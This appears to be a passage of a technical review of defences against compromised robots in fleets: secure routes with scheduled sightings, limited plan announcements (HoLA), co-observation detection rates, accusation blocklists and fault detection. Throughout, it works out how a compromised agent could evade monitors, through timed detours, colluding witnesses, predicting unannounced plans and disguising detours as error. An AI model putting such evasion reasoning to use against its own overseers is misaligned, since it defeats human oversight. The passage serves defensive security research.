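The optimiser improves routes gradually, so it can get stuck. If the first rough route passes a forbidden zone on the left, it may never switch to the right, even if that would be better. Yang and Tron therefore gave it a good starting point, using a plan and an observation schedule from the 2019 grid solver. This worked for three robots, but their method, as tested, still relied on the slow solver to decide which robots should meet.

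*Research Thrusts* (Tron, 2025) describes the method's guarantees as "sound but incomplete". If the finished routes obey all the rules, they are secure, but if the optimiser fails, a secure plan may still exist. The 2019 solver, by contrast, would always determine whether a secure plan exists if it had unlimited time, but in practice it often runs out.

The running totals can also show which rule the routes can't satisfy, because that rule's total keeps growing round after round. Yang and Tron suggest using this to detect impossible problems. However, the mathematical result they cite is for convex problems, where an optimiser can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best. Planning routes around obstacles isn't a convex problem, so a growing total is a warning that the problem may be impossible rather than proof that it is.

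### The three-robot mapping test

Yang and Tron tried the full method on three robots that had to map a 10 m square room in 20 steps. The room contained an obstacle and two forbidden zones, and each robot could drive up to 0.5 m per step.

At first there was no secure plan, because robot 3 worked alone in one corner. In the 2021 version of the test, set in a room 8 m across, Yang and Tron scheduled only one meeting between robot 3 and another robot, 18 seconds into a 20-second run. At 0.5 m per second, a compromised robot 3 could have driven 9 m, more than the width of the room, before another robot was due to meet it.

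They solved the problem by adding a checkpoint, such as a fixed security camera, that robot 3 had to pass at step 8. This divided the 9 m into stretches of 4 m and 5 m. The optimiser could then keep every ellipse out of both forbidden zones, although one corner of the room went unexplored. (The method also treats the end of each route as a known position, so something has to confirm that the robots really arrive.)

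An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of how much such rules can reduce the information robots gather. In 2020, Yang and Tron scored each point in a room by how much information three robots gathered about it, and tried to make the lowest score as high as possible. Without any forbidden zones or meetings, the lowest score was 1.8. With two forbidden zones and one meeting, it was 1.4, and with a second meeting and a compulsory stop it was 1.3. Part of the drop is due to the forbidden zones, which the robots would have had to avoid anyway, so the meetings alone lowered the score by less than these figures suggest.

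They also ran the version with one meeting on three real wheeled robots, none of which played the attacker. The robots followed their routes and met as planned, which shows that real robots can do this at least in a laboratory where motion-capture cameras track their positions.

The 2020 planner did not prevent collisions between robots, and the 2024 paper still listed collision avoidance as future work. The omission matters because the method deliberately brings robots close together, and a warehouse would need to fix it before using the planner.

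### Spare robots that move between teams

Adding cameras isn't always possible, for example when robots explore unfamiliar ground. In 2024, Yang and Tron proposed adding robots instead. The original robots keep the routes that are best for the task, and the added ones travel around to provide the sightings.

The simplest version puts a second robot on every route, so that the two can always check on each other. Tron notes that this can secure any plan. But it doubles the size of the fleet, and it fails if both robots in a pair are compromised. Yang and Tron tried to do better by letting spare robots switch routes. The robots that share a route at a given time form a sub-team, and planning works like this:

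1. Plan the best routes for the task, ignoring security, and assign one robot to stay on each.
2. Mark checkpoints on each route where another robot has to be present. Starting from the beginning of the route, the program goes as far as it can before the ellipse would touch a forbidden zone, and puts a checkpoint there. It does the same backwards from the end, then repeats the process for any gap in the middle.
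3. Look for links between routes that a spare robot could drive in time to meet the other sub-team. The spare robot could itself be compromised, so the program keeps a link only if the ellipse between departure and arrival also avoids the forbidden zones.
4. Choose paths for the spare robots so that at least one of them is present at every checkpoint.

The last step is to send the spare robots along the routes and links so that at least one passes through every checkpoint. This is a network flow problem in which each spare robot is one indivisible unit of flow. All the routes and links lead forward in time, so the flow can't go in circles. Yang and Tron say that this makes the problem solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Placing the checkpoints as well as possible is probably much harder, which is why step 2 uses a rule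 of thumb.

The planner tries to use few spare robots, but it also gives a bonus each time a spare robot switches routes. In the published test, ten switches counted as much as using one fewer robot. The planner rewards switching because robots that always travel together could hide each other's deviations if an attacker controlled both, and switching lets other robots observe them.

Yang and Tron tested this on the mapping task. Two spare robots weren't enough for a secure plan, but three were. The robots covered the room much better than in the earlier secure plan, and they no longer needed the fixed checkpoint.

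Switching routes saved at most one robot in this test, compared with giving every route a spare robot. That would have taken three spares if the test had the same three-route set-up as before, according to the paper's text, or four if it was a four-robot task, according to a figure caption. Tron says the method can typically reduce the number of extra robots, and it may well do so on larger maps where routes often pass near each other. The 2024 paper also shows plans for four and seven sub-teams, but it doesn't report how many robots they saved.

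In a warehouse, a few fixed cameras would probably be cheaper than extra robots. Three robots and one checkpoint made the same mapping task secure, though they left a corner unexplored. Without the checkpoint, it took about twice as many robots. Extra robots make more sense where there is nowhere to put a camera, or where the fleet already has idle robots.

### Tasks that appear during the mission

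All these plans assume the controller knows the robots' tasks in advance. If a new task comes up halfway through, sending a robot to do it might break the observation schedule or give a compromised robot an excuse to be away from its team. Yang and Tron (2025) therefore let a robot leave its sub-team for a new task only if another robot stays on the route and the departing robot rejoins by the latest safe time.

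The ellipse shows why such a deadline is needed. Suppose a robot leaves its team and is due to rejoin it 4 m further along the route, and a forbidden point lies 1.4 m to the left of the midpoint between the two places. At 0.5 m per step, the robot could visit the forbidden point and rejoin the team in 10 steps, so the latest safe time for it to rejoin is nine steps after it leaves.

Now suppose the new task is to the right of the route. If it is 1 m from the midpoint, the trip is 4.47 m, and the robot can just make it in nine steps. If it is 1.2 m away, the trip takes 10 steps, and the controller can't safely allow it. A robot with enough time for that task would also have enough time to visit the forbidden point, and its teammates couldn't tell which it had done.

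A compromised robot could also use the time allotted for a task to drive elsewhere. If picking something up takes two steps, the robot could use both to drive, so even the task 1 m away becomes unsafe unless the robot can do it instantly. For tasks that take longer, the controller would need a witness or a camera at the task, or a rejoining point further along the route so that the robot has to spend more of its time catching up.

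In a team of two, the departure also leaves the other robot unobserved. That robot's route then has to be safe until the first one returns or another robot comes along.

### Secure plans need punctual robots

The ellipses are drawn for robots that arrive exactly on time, but real robots are often late. The controller can allow for this by accepting slightly late sightings, but a compromised robot can then use the extra time for a longer detour.

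In the example with 10 steps between sightings, suppose the controller raises the alarm only if the robot is more than one step late. The robot then has 11 steps, and the half-width of its ellipse grows from 1.5 m to 1.89 m. A forbidden point 1.6 m from the midpoint was secure under the strict schedule but no longer is. To allow for two late steps, the planner would have to keep forbidden zones at least 2.24 m away.

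An operator could keep the schedule strict and accept false alarms, or allow for delays and plan more sightings to compensate for the looser timing. More sightings also cause delays, since a robot that arrives on time may have to wait for a late witness. None of the experiments with secure routes measured this trade-off, which may matter more in daily use than the extra distance.

The remaining obstacle is scale. Yang and Tron say that their 2020 software also scales poorly to many robots or long missions, and the largest published test of secure routes on an open floor had seven sub-teams. In 2023, Wardega and colleagues took a less demanding approach for fleets of tens to hundreds of robots. They combined the robots' sightings with shorter announcements, so that an attacker knows less about what the other robots will do next.

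## Does it help to tell robots less of the plan?

Telling robots less helps, but mainly if they also report which other robots they see. To get a robot into a forbidden zone and back on time, an attacker has to know how much time is available, which the controller's announcements reveal. In 2023, Wardega and colleagues proposed horizon-limiting announcements (HoLA), a defence that keeps the routes exactly as an ordinary planner makes them and limits only how many steps the controller reveals at once.

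### Why a stealthy attacker needs to see ahead

Suppose robot 12 is at (3,1) at step 4, directly below the forbidden cell (3,2), and the plan has it wait there through steps 5 and 6. Robot 9 waits at (6,1), three cells to the right, for the same two steps. Robots see only adjacent cells, so neither sees the other.

If the controller has announced steps 5 and 6, the attacker can send robot 12 into the forbidden cell at step 5 and bring it back at step 6, certain that nobody will notice.

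Now suppose the controller has announced only step 5. The attacker still knows that no robot will be next to (3,2) at that step, but doesn't know what happens at step 6. The next announcement might send robot 12 right to (4,1) and robot 9 left to (5,1), where they should see each other. Robot 12 would need two moves to get from (3,2) to (4,1) but would have time for only one, so robot 9 would report it missing. A stealthy attacker, who deviates only if certain of success, therefore keeps robot 12 on its route. At step 5 the controller announces step 6, and the attacker faces the same problem with step 7 unknown.

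Robot 12 has enough spare time for the detour in both cases. With the shorter announcement, the attacker can't find that out until it is too late to make the detour. But an attacker willing to risk the detour would have gone undetected, because both robots stay where they are in the real plan.

### The definition in symbols

Let α(t) be the announcement at step t. A continuation is any valid plan z for the whole fleet that begins with the announced moves, written z ≽ α(t). The announcements are horizon-limiting if, for every robot a and every step t,

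∀y ∃z (z ≽ α(t) ∧ Exposes(z, y)).

Here y is any deviation by robot a that begins at step t and enters a forbidden cell. Exposes(z, y) means that if z were the real plan and robot a took path y, at least one other robot's report would differ from the one z implies. In words, for every such deviation, there is some way the plan might continue that would reveal it.

(The published formula is slightly different. It compares the reports under z with those that the other robots would send while following the real plan. Read literally, it would be enough for two healthy robots to meet in z but not in the real plan, even if both were far from robot a. The proof of the checking method uses the meaning given here.)

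The formula for attack-proof plans has the quantifiers in the opposite order, ∃x ∀y. HoLA requires only one exposing continuation for each path, and different paths can have different ones. This would be useless against an attacker who knew the plan, but it works against a stealthy attacker who has to choose a path before learning which continuation is real.

Wardega and colleagues state as a theorem that no stealthy attacker will attempt an attack when announcements are horizon-limiting. This follows almost directly from the definitions. A stealthy attacker deviates only if no continuation would expose the robot, and under horizon-limiting announcements, every path into the zone has a continuation that would.

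Announcing an extra step rules out some continuations of the plan, so a longer announcement can only make the attacker more certain. The controller starts with a long announcement and shortens it until it passes the check. The announcement must include at least one step, because the robots need to know their next move.

### How the controller checks an announcement

The controller can't list every continuation, since there are far too many. Wardega and colleagues use a shortcut that follows where robots could be rather than what complete plans could look like:

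1. Treat one robot, a, as compromised and all the others as healthy.
2. Put every robot where the announcement says it will be, for as long as the announcement lasts.
3. After that, let the robots spread out. At each further step, mark every cell that each robot could have reached by then, leaving out moves that would collide with a robot whose position is still known.
4. Stop at the first step when robot a could be next to a cell that another robot could occupy. This is the first possible sighting.
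5. Look for a detour that takes robot a through the forbidden zone, avoids every cell that another robot might see on the way, and reaches the place of the possible sighting on time.
6. If there is a possible sighting that no such detour can reach on time, the announcement passes for robot a. Repeat the check for the other robots.

With a one-step announcement, the robots in the example start to spread out at step 6. Robot 12 could then be at (4,1) and robot 9 at (5,1). No path through (3,2) reaches (4,1) by step 6, so the announcement passes. With a two-step announcement, the first possible sighting is at step 7. Robot 12 then has time to visit (3,2), return to (3,1) and go on to (4,1), so the announcement fails and the controller has to shorten it.

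While the robots spread out, the program lets healthy robots pass through each other, which real ones can't do. It may therefore mark a cell for robot 9 that it couldn't reach because robot 7 was in the way. Wardega and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because robot 7 could then be in that cell instead and would be an equally good witness. So whenever the program finds a possible sighting, at least one valid continuation contains it. This makes the method sound, meaning that any announcement that passes is horizon-limiting.

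The method is also incomplete, meaning that it can reject an announcement that no stealthy attacker could use. The program stops at the first possible sighting, but a later sighting might expose a detour that gets past the first. The controller then announces fewer steps than it safely could, which reduces efficiency somewhat but doesn't weaken security.

### What happened in the tests

The tests used 100 benchmark problems on the 32 × 32 grids described earlier, with 10 to 100 robots. For bold attackers, Wardega and colleagues ran 100 simulations of each scenario, choosing the compromised robot and forbidden cell at random each time. The table shows the share of intrusions the controller missed.

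| Steps announced | Missed with self-reports only | Missed with co-observations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 16% |
| More than 25 | About 94% | 64% |

Shortening the announcements made little difference with self-reports alone. Co-observations with long announcements caught more intrusions but still missed most of them. Combining co-observations with shorter announcements caught 84%.

Co-observations also kept some attackers from reaching their target. About 46% of the bold attackers reached the forbidden cell when robots didn't report sightings, compared with about 33% when they did. This is probably because an attacker trying to appear for scheduled sightings can't always fit in a detour to the cell.

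The 16% figure is for a controller that always announces a single step. HoLA announces as many steps as it can while still deterring stealthy attackers, so bold attackers also learn more. With 100 robots, HoLA missed 22% of intrusions, compared with nearly all when the controller announced the full plan and relied on self-reports. HoLA did worse with smaller fleets. An operator who worries mainly about bold attackers would therefore do better to announce one step at a time, even when the check allows more.

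Wardega and colleagues also tested a release scheme designed for warehouses, which revealed about 13 steps of each robot's route on average. The scheme comes from *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues, 2019) and was developed partly at Amazon Robotics. Combined with co-observations, it missed about 37% of the intrusions. An operator who already uses such a scheme could therefore catch more than half of the bold attackers just by collecting co-observations.

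How far ahead the attacker can see also depends on how often the controller sends announcements. If it sends the next ten steps at every step, the attacker always sees ten steps ahead. If it sends ten steps only when the robots have finished the previous ten, the attacker sees ten steps ahead right after an announcement but only one just before the next. The second schedule uses a tenth of the messages and reveals less on average, but the attacker can wait for a new announcement before deciding whether to deviate.

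Stealthy attackers stay on their routes unless they are certain, so there was nothing to simulate. Wardega and colleagues instead ran the check for ten possible attackers and ten possible forbidden cells. It passed in about 98% of the scenarios with one-step announcements and about 90% with long ones. This is an average gain of only about eight percentage points, perhaps because many of the randomly chosen cells were out of reach anyway. Hiding the plan should matter more in sparse fleets, which did much worse than crowded ones when announcements were long.

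### Running times and two sets of figures

The check took 48 seconds on average for a fleet of 10 robots and 2.11 minutes for 100, on one core of a 2015 desktop processor. No scenario took longer than six minutes. For comparison, the planner needed up to a minute to find the routes.

These figures come from the results section of the full paper. The introduction gives a maximum of two minutes to check 100 robots, but the average in the results is slightly longer than that. Wardega and colleagues also estimate that an eight-core machine would cut the longest run from six minutes to 45 seconds, because it can check the robots separately. That assumes the work divides perfectly among eight cores, but the processor they name, an Intel Core i7-6700, has four cores that run two threads each.

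Two minutes may be too slow for a busy warehouse. With 100 robots, the check took roughly 2.6 seconds per step over an average plan of 49 steps, so a single core can't keep up if a robot crosses a cell in one second. Several newer cores probably could, but a controller that has to try many announcement lengths would need more time.

In the short version of the paper, published at a conference in 2023, Wardega and colleagues report that HoLA secured 95% of scenarios against stealthy attackers and that co-observations detected bold attackers in 80%. In the full paper, both figures vary with the announcement length. The share of scenarios that passed the check ranges from about 90% to 98%, and the share of intrusions detected ranges from 36% to 84%. The 80% therefore applies to a controller that announces only a few steps, not to co-observations in general.

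### How much is the guarantee worth?

The guarantee applies only to attackers who refuse all risk. An announcement passes the check if at least one continuation would expose the robot, however unlikely that continuation is. It might pass because the attacker would probably be caught, or only because of a manoeuvre that no real fleet would ever carry out, and an operator who knows only that it passed can't tell which.

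About 2% of the scenarios failed the check even with one-step announcements, the shortest the controller can make. Some of these failures may be false alarms, because the check is incomplete. In others, the robot may be so close to the forbidden zone, and so far from the rest of the fleet, that no continuation would expose it in time. The controller would then need to change the routes or get help from a fixed camera.

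Another objection, which the experiments did not test, is that an attacker may be able to work out the next steps without any announcement, because planners are predictable. In the example, the attacker held back because robot 9 might move left. But suppose robot 9 is carrying a shelf to a station on the right. The check counts a move to the left because it would be valid, but a planner that looks for short routes would hardly ever choose it.

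The planner in the 2023 tests was ECBS, whose method is public. Its 30% limit on extra travel time excludes many valid continuations in which robots wander. An attacker who knew the map, the robots' current positions and their goals could run the same program and predict most of the moves. With the same settings, it might reproduce the plan exactly. The goals would be the hardest to learn, though an attacker could guess some from which robots are carrying shelves.

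If this is right, even an attacker who accepts no risk could sometimes go ahead after an announcement had passed the check. The miss rates for bold attackers would also be too low, because the simulated attackers didn't try to guess unannounced moves. A controller could make prediction harder by choosing at random among several plans of similar length. It could also count only the continuations its planner might actually produce, but those are much harder to work out than the places robots could physically reach.

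### What short announcements cost

A robot that knows only its next cell has to be ready to stop there. Cao (2026), in *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution*, simulated forklifts that drive at up to 1.6 metres per second and brake at 0.8 metres per second squared, so they need 1.6 metres to stop from full speed. If cells are one metre long, a forklift must know at least its next two cells to keep driving at full speed. If the next message might take half a second to arrive, the forklift could travel another 0.8 metres before receiving it, so it must know at least three.

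Hönig and colleagues report that in a 2019 simulation of a warehouse with 50 robots, the packing stations were in use 24% of the time when robots could queue several moves and drive through them smoothly. When the controller sent one move at a time, the figure fell to 9%. But sending one move at a time also made every robot wait until the whole fleet had finished its current move. Short announcements don't require that wait, so they would probably reduce station use by less than this comparison suggests.

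Faster ways of running a fleet tend to reveal more of the plan to each robot. In one common scheme, a robot may enter a cell only after the controller has confirmed that the previous robot has left. The second robot often brakes for a cell that would have been free by the time it arrived, and slow messages make this worse. *WinkTPG* (Yan, Smith and Li, 2025) avoids much of the braking by planning all the robots' speeds together in advance, which improved the results by up to 51.7%. But a robot that receives its speeds for the next several cells also learns where it should be for some time, and HoLA may have to withhold that information.

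Announcing fewer steps at a time also makes robots depend more on the network. Nita-Rotaru's *(Byzantine) Attacks and Defenses in Multi-Robot Systems* states that the HoLA model assumes no message is ever lost. If each announcement to a robot instead had a 1% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least one over a 49-step plan with one-step announcements would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁹, or about 39%. With ten steps per announcement, the robot would need five messages, and the chance would fall to about 5%. A robot that misses a one-step announcement has to stop until the next one arrives, and may then be late for a sighting and set off a false alarm.

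Still, many operators may already be accepting part of this drawback. According to Cao, industrial systems send robots only part of their routes because new tasks and unexpected delays make long commitments hard to manage. Cao's system, which ran in a warehouse for three days, caps the number of steps it releases per round and lowers the cap when the planner can't resolve a conflict in time. The design doesn't address security, but a controller built this way could use HoLA's check to set the cap.

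The effect of shorter announcements on deliveries also depends on the number of robots. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated controllers that planned between one and ten seconds ahead. Planning a short way ahead and replanning frequently led to more deliveries when there were few robots, while planning further ahead and less often worked better when there were many. A controller can plan a long way ahead and announce only the first step. But if it announces everything it plans, the needs of security and delivery are fairly compatible, because sparse fleets need short announcements most and seem to lose little by planning that way, while longer announcements usually pass the check in crowded fleets.

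### How VDA 5050 releases routes

VDA 5050 is an optional industry standard for messages between mobile robots and the software that controls them. The current version is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), which the German car industry's association developed together with the engineering association VDMA. The standard describes a route as a series of points (nodes) and the connections between them, and it divides the route into two parts:

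- The "base" is the part that the controller has released. The robot may drive along it and must stop at its last node unless the controller has extended it by then.
- The "horizon" is the part that the controller currently plans for the robot after that. The robot may not enter it yet.

In one of the standard's examples, the robot has permission to drive through nodes f, d and g, and can see that b and h should come next. An update then releases b and h and adds a new node, i, to the horizon.

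An operator using HoLA with VDA 5050 would have to consider both the base and the horizon. In HoLA's terms, only the base counts as announced. The controller can change or delete the horizon at any time, so a stealthy attacker couldn't rely on it to know the robot's later moves, but a bold attacker could, because it is the controller's best guess about where the robot will go. The standard allows orders without a horizon, so an operator concerned about security can leave it out.

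Operators might want a long base because orders travel over wireless networks with no guarantee of delivery. Under the rules for the base, a robot that loses its connection continues to the last released node and then stops. With ten nodes released, it may drive through a short outage, but with only one it will stop almost at once. The standard also recommends extending the base before the robot reaches its end, so that the robot can keep moving smoothly.

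A short base also has a safety advantage. Because messages can get lost, the controller can't change the base after sending it and has to assume the robot has already driven it. It can send a cancellation, but VDA warns that this is unreliable too. Suppose a worker steps into aisle 4 and the controller closes the aisle. A healthy robot with a long base through the aisle may drive in anyway, while one with a short base will stop before the aisle and wait for a new route.

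In the HoLA model, the controller broadcasts each announcement to the whole fleet so that robots can anticipate collisions, as Nita-Rotaru explains, whereas VDA 5050 sends each robot its orders on its own channel. A compromised robot that could read only its own channel would have much less information for planning an attack than the attackers in the 2023 tests had. But the standard leaves security to the people who configure the message server, and they determine whether one robot can also read another's orders.

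## What if the robots that report are mistaken or compromised?

Every sighting involves two robots, and either could be at fault when a report doesn't match the plan. Suppose robots A and B are due to pass each other at step 20. Each should report seeing the other, but B's report doesn't mention A. Under the detection rule that Wardega and colleagues proposed in 2023, this mismatch raises the alarm but doesn't show the controller what went wrong.

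| What happened | A's report | B's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A strayed | On route, saw B (false) | Didn't see A |
| B lied | On route, saw B | Didn't see A (false) |
| B's camera failed | On route, saw B | Didn't see A |
| A was late | Behind schedule, didn't see B | Didn't see A |
| B was late | On route, didn't see B | Behind schedule, didn't see A |

The controller receives the same pair of reports whether A strayed, B lied or B's camera failed. Lateness is easier to recognise, because an honest robot reports that its move failed. But a compromised A could claim to be stuck behind a fallen box while driving somewhere else, and the controller would have to send another robot to look.

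A third robot may be able to settle the matter. If robot C saw A in the wrong aisle at step 20, then either A strayed or B and C are both lying. In general, if at most F robots are compromised, F + 1 matching reports from different robots must include at least one from an honest robot. (An honest robot can still be wrong, of course.)

Past reports also help show which robot is at fault. A broken camera will miss every robot that passes, whereas many witnesses will fail to report a robot that often strays. If A is the only robot that B fails to report, and every other witness reports A on time, B is probably lying.

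As a precaution, the controller could stop both the reporting robot and the one it reports until it has more information. An attacker could then disable honest robots by having compromised ones report them, but would lose a compromised robot each time.

### When two robots vouch for each other

If A and B are working together, like robots 7 and 12 in an earlier example, there may be no mismatch. An accomplice turns two short gaps between sightings into one long one. In the example where a robot had 10 steps to travel between two sightings 4 m apart, an extra sighting halfway reduced how far it could stray to either side from 1.5 m to 0.75 m. If the halfway witness is an accomplice, the robot can stray 1.5 m again. Yang and Tron's definition of a secure plan is little help here, because it relies on the next witness to report the robot missing.

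The obvious remedy is more witnesses per sighting. Suppose 3 of 30 robots are compromised and know about each other, and each sighting has one witness, in effect picked at random. The chance that a compromised robot's next witness is an accomplice is 2 in 29, or about 7%. But the attacker can wait, and over 100 sightings the chance of at least one such witness is 99.9%. With two witnesses per sighting, both would have to be accomplices, and the chance over 100 sightings falls to about 22%. With three witnesses it is zero, because each compromised robot has only two accomplices.

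The drawback is that several robots have to be in the same place at the same time. The 2019 planner often ran out of time even when one honest witness was enough.

### Discarding extreme values

Robots without a central controller face a similar problem when they need to agree on a number, such as the position of a target they are following. In a simple method, each robot repeatedly averages its own value with those of the robots it can hear. If a single robot never changes its value, all the others will eventually converge to that value.

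Zhang and Sundaram (2011), in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*, described a widely used defence called Weighted-Mean Subsequence Reduced (W-MSR). It assumes that no honest robot has more than F compromised neighbours. At each step, every honest robot does the following:

1. It ranks the values received from its neighbours.
2. Of the values higher than its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the lowest values.
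3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and whatever is left.

For example, suppose F is 1. A robot estimates the target at 10.0 m and receives 9.8, 10.1, 10.3 and 50 from its neighbours. It discards 50 and 9.8, then averages the remaining values with its own, equally weighted, to get 10.13. A false value above every honest one will be among the F highest, so the robot will discard it. A compromised robot can get a value such as 10.2 accepted, but this does little harm. If the honest robots reach agreement, the result will lie within the range of their original values.

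The robots need a well-connected network to reach agreement. Zhang and Sundaram proved that a "(2F + 1)-robust" network is enough. In such a network, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one robot has 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group. Even if that robot discards F of the values from those neighbours and another F come from compromised robots, it still uses at least one honest value from outside its group.

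Having many links isn't enough by itself. Suppose there are 20 robots in two groups of ten, and F is 2. Each robot can hear everyone in its own group and two robots in the other. This network is hard to break up, since you would have to remove 11 robots to split it. But if one group starts at 10 and the other at 20, every robot will discard the two outside values as extremes. The groups will never agree, although none of the robots is compromised. (In their 2023 paper on swarms, Wardega and colleagues give the requirement as (2F + 1)-connectivity. The example shows that this is too weak, because the network is 11-connected and only 5 would be needed.)

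Other methods work with (2F + 1)-connectivity, but they require each robot to know the whole network and do much more computation. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) presents W-MSR's stronger requirement as a tradeoff for an algorithm that is practical to run. Moving robots must also preserve the necessary links, a problem that *Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (2024) addresses.

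W-MSR also requires the operator to choose F in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low. New information spreads slowly too. If only two robots see the target move and F is 2, their neighbours may discard both reports as extremes, so at least F + 1 robots have to see the move.

W-MSR is also a poor fit for missed sightings, because "A was there" and "A wasn't there" have no sensible average. The controller needs a way to decide which robots to stop trusting.

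### The Decentralized Blocklist Protocol

Wardega and colleagues proposed such a method in 2023 for swarms without a central controller. Robots accuse others they catch misbehaving, and each robot uses the accusations to decide which others to ignore. The protocol assumes that the swarm's membership is fixed and that robots have the issued identities mentioned earlier, which they use to sign their messages.

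An accusation is a signed message that names the accused robot. The grounds for making one depend on the task. When robots are following a target, an honest robot accuses the sender of a reported sighting in any of these cases:

- The report arrived faster than messages can travel through the network.
- The accuser is so close to the reported location that it should see the target too, but doesn't.
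- The accuser can see the target, and it is too far from the reported location to have moved there since.
- Two reports from the same sender imply that the target moved faster than it can.

The accusations then spread by flooding, in which every honest robot forwards each one it receives. A compromised robot can withhold an accusation but can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

To decide which robots to ignore, each robot treats every accusation as a line between the accuser and the accused. It then finds a maximum matching, which is the largest possible set of lines where no two share a robot, and ignores both robots on each line in that set.

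In the earlier example with seven robots, numbered 0 to 6, the two liars are robots 1 and 6. Robot 3 can see the real target and accuses them both. Robot 0 drives to the place that robot 1 reported, finds nothing and accuses robot 1. Robot 5 does the same with robot 6. The lines are therefore 3–1, 3–6, 0–1 and 5–6. The published matching contains 0–1 and 3–6, so the others ignore robots 0, 1, 3 and 6 and still accept reports from 2, 4 and 5.

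The other robots ignore honest robots 0 and 3 because they have only the accusations to go on and can't tell which robots are compromised. If honest robots never make a mistaken accusation, every line has at least one compromised robot on it. Lines in the matching don't share robots, so F compromised robots allow at most F lines. The others therefore ignore at most F honest robots, however many false accusations the attacker makes.

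The harm in the example is still considerable, because robot 3 is the only one that can see the target. The others will ignore its reports and must wait until robot 2, 4 or 5 gets close enough to see it. The matching 0–1 and 5–6 is just as large and would have spared robot 3, but nothing in the method favors it.

### What the guarantee requires

Wardega and colleagues proved that all honest robots will eventually have the same blocklist, as long as accusations can still reach every honest robot when any F robots refuse to pass them on. The proof does not limit how long this can take. If some accusations don't get through, different robots may ignore different peers.

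To guarantee that the blocklist contains every compromised robot, there must also be enough accusations, spread over enough honest robots. Any group of k compromised robots must have lines to at least k different honest ones (Hall's marriage condition). If robot 3 were the only accuser in the example, it could be matched with only one of the two liars, and the other would be left off the blocklist.

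A line counts whichever robot made the accusation. So a compromised robot that falsely accuses an honest one also helps to get itself blocked.

The same idea could work in a warehouse. The controller receives all the reports, so it could treat each missed sighting as an accusation and compute the matching itself, without flooding. But blocking a robot in this protocol only means ignoring its messages, so a robot on its way to a forbidden zone can keep driving. The controller would also have to warn people and keep other robots out of the way. If A's only witness is an accomplice, nobody makes an accusation.

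### How the blocklist did in simulation

Wardega and colleagues tried the protocol on three tasks, with roughly a third of the robots compromised each time.

| Task | Honest robots | Compromised robots | False information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following a target | 200 | 100 | A target about 0.4 m from the sender |
| Setting clocks | 100 | 45 | A time 1,000 steps ahead |
| Estimating positions | 120 | 50 | A position up to 20 m off in each direction |

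In the tracking test, the honest robots had blocked all 100 attackers by about step 400 according to the text, or step 200 according to a figure caption. They then followed the target with almost no error. In the clock test, blocking all the attackers took about 400 steps, and until then they could still push the honest robots' clocks 1,000 steps ahead. In the position test, the honest robots blocked the attackers quickly, and their errors returned to normal. Without the protocol, the errors stayed high.

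W-MSR did badly in the tracking and clock tests, and it can't be applied to the position task. With F set to 100 for tracking, the robots discarded so many values that information about the target couldn't spread. With F at 15, some robots followed the target, but the attackers kept their influence throughout. The clock test gave similar results with F at 45 and at 10. These are hard conditions for W-MSR, which earlier studies had used with one or two attackers in swarms of no more than 20 robots.

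The results may not show how many honest robots the blocklist would exclude. In the clock test, 50 of the honest robots were "anchors" that could read the correct time, and only anchors made accusations. As many as 45 of them could therefore have been blocked, leaving five that the others would believe. The simulated attackers also relied on false observations, and nothing in the description of the tests suggests that they tried to get particular honest robots blocked.

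### When honest robots make mistakes

The guarantee assumes that honest robots never accuse each other. Wardega and colleagues left mistaken accusations to future work, but such mistakes would be common in a real fleet. Suppose that robot X correctly accuses compromised robot M and then, because of a dirty lens, also accuses honest robot Y. Both accusations involve X, so the matching can use only one. If it pairs X with Y, the fleet will ignore two honest robots and go on trusting M.

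Even rare mistakes by honest robots can cause frequent false alarms. If a fleet has 1,000 scheduled sightings an hour and the honest robots miss 1 in 1,000, the controller will get about one false alarm an hour, while a real attack might happen once a year. The staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The controller could raise an alarm only after other robots have missed the same robot twice in a row. If misses were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every six weeks, but they often aren't, because a robot that is late for one sighting will probably be late for the next. This rule also lets an attacker miss one sighting without raising an alarm. If witnesses pass the same spot every 10 steps, skipping one sighting doubles how far a robot can go and still return in time, from five cells to ten. Allowing for late arrivals has a similar effect, as the earlier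 example with ellipses showed.

### How often does fault detection blame the wrong robot?

Faults can also spread, which makes it harder to find the robot with the original fault. A robot that breaks down in an aisle makes its neighbours perform badly too, so a simple vote on which robots are doing badly may flag them all. *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection* (Cui, 2026) tested a way to tell faulty robots from their victims.

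Each robot keeps two "stress" scores. Its internal score rises when its own performance drops, and its external score rises when it receives stress signals from its neighbours. It then calculates the internal share of its total stress. If the share is above 0.6, the robot is probably the source of the trouble, and it takes itself out of service when its total stress reaches 0.30. If the share is 0.4 or less, the robot is probably a victim, and it takes itself out of service at 0.45. A victim can return to work once its stress falls.

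In a simulated run with 60 robots, half of them faulty, the method isolated all 30 faulty robots and 2 of the 30 healthy ones, a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. In a test with 120 robots, the rate was 5.7%, compared with 16.2% for a version that used the same threshold for every robot.

Communication failures made the method much less accurate. In runs with 120 robots, 30% of them faulty, it wrongly isolated an average of 4.1 healthy robots (about 5% of the healthy robots) when all messages got through and 18.2 (about 22%) when none did.

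In a test where 25% of the robots were faulty, 89.5% of the robots that Cui's method removed were faulty. The figure for voting was only 27.8%, hardly better than picking robots at random.

These simulations had no sensor noise, so real false-alarm rates would probably be higher. More importantly, the method is for faulty robots that report honestly. A compromised robot could report no stress and stay in service. It could presumably also send strong stress signals until its healthy neighbours took themselves out of service.

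### How far can a robot stray before it looks suspicious?

If honest robots sometimes end up in the wrong place, a compromised one can pass off a deliberate detour as bad luck. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) studies how well this can work. In its model, a supervisor gives a robot a policy to follow and can see where the robot goes, but not what it is trying to do.

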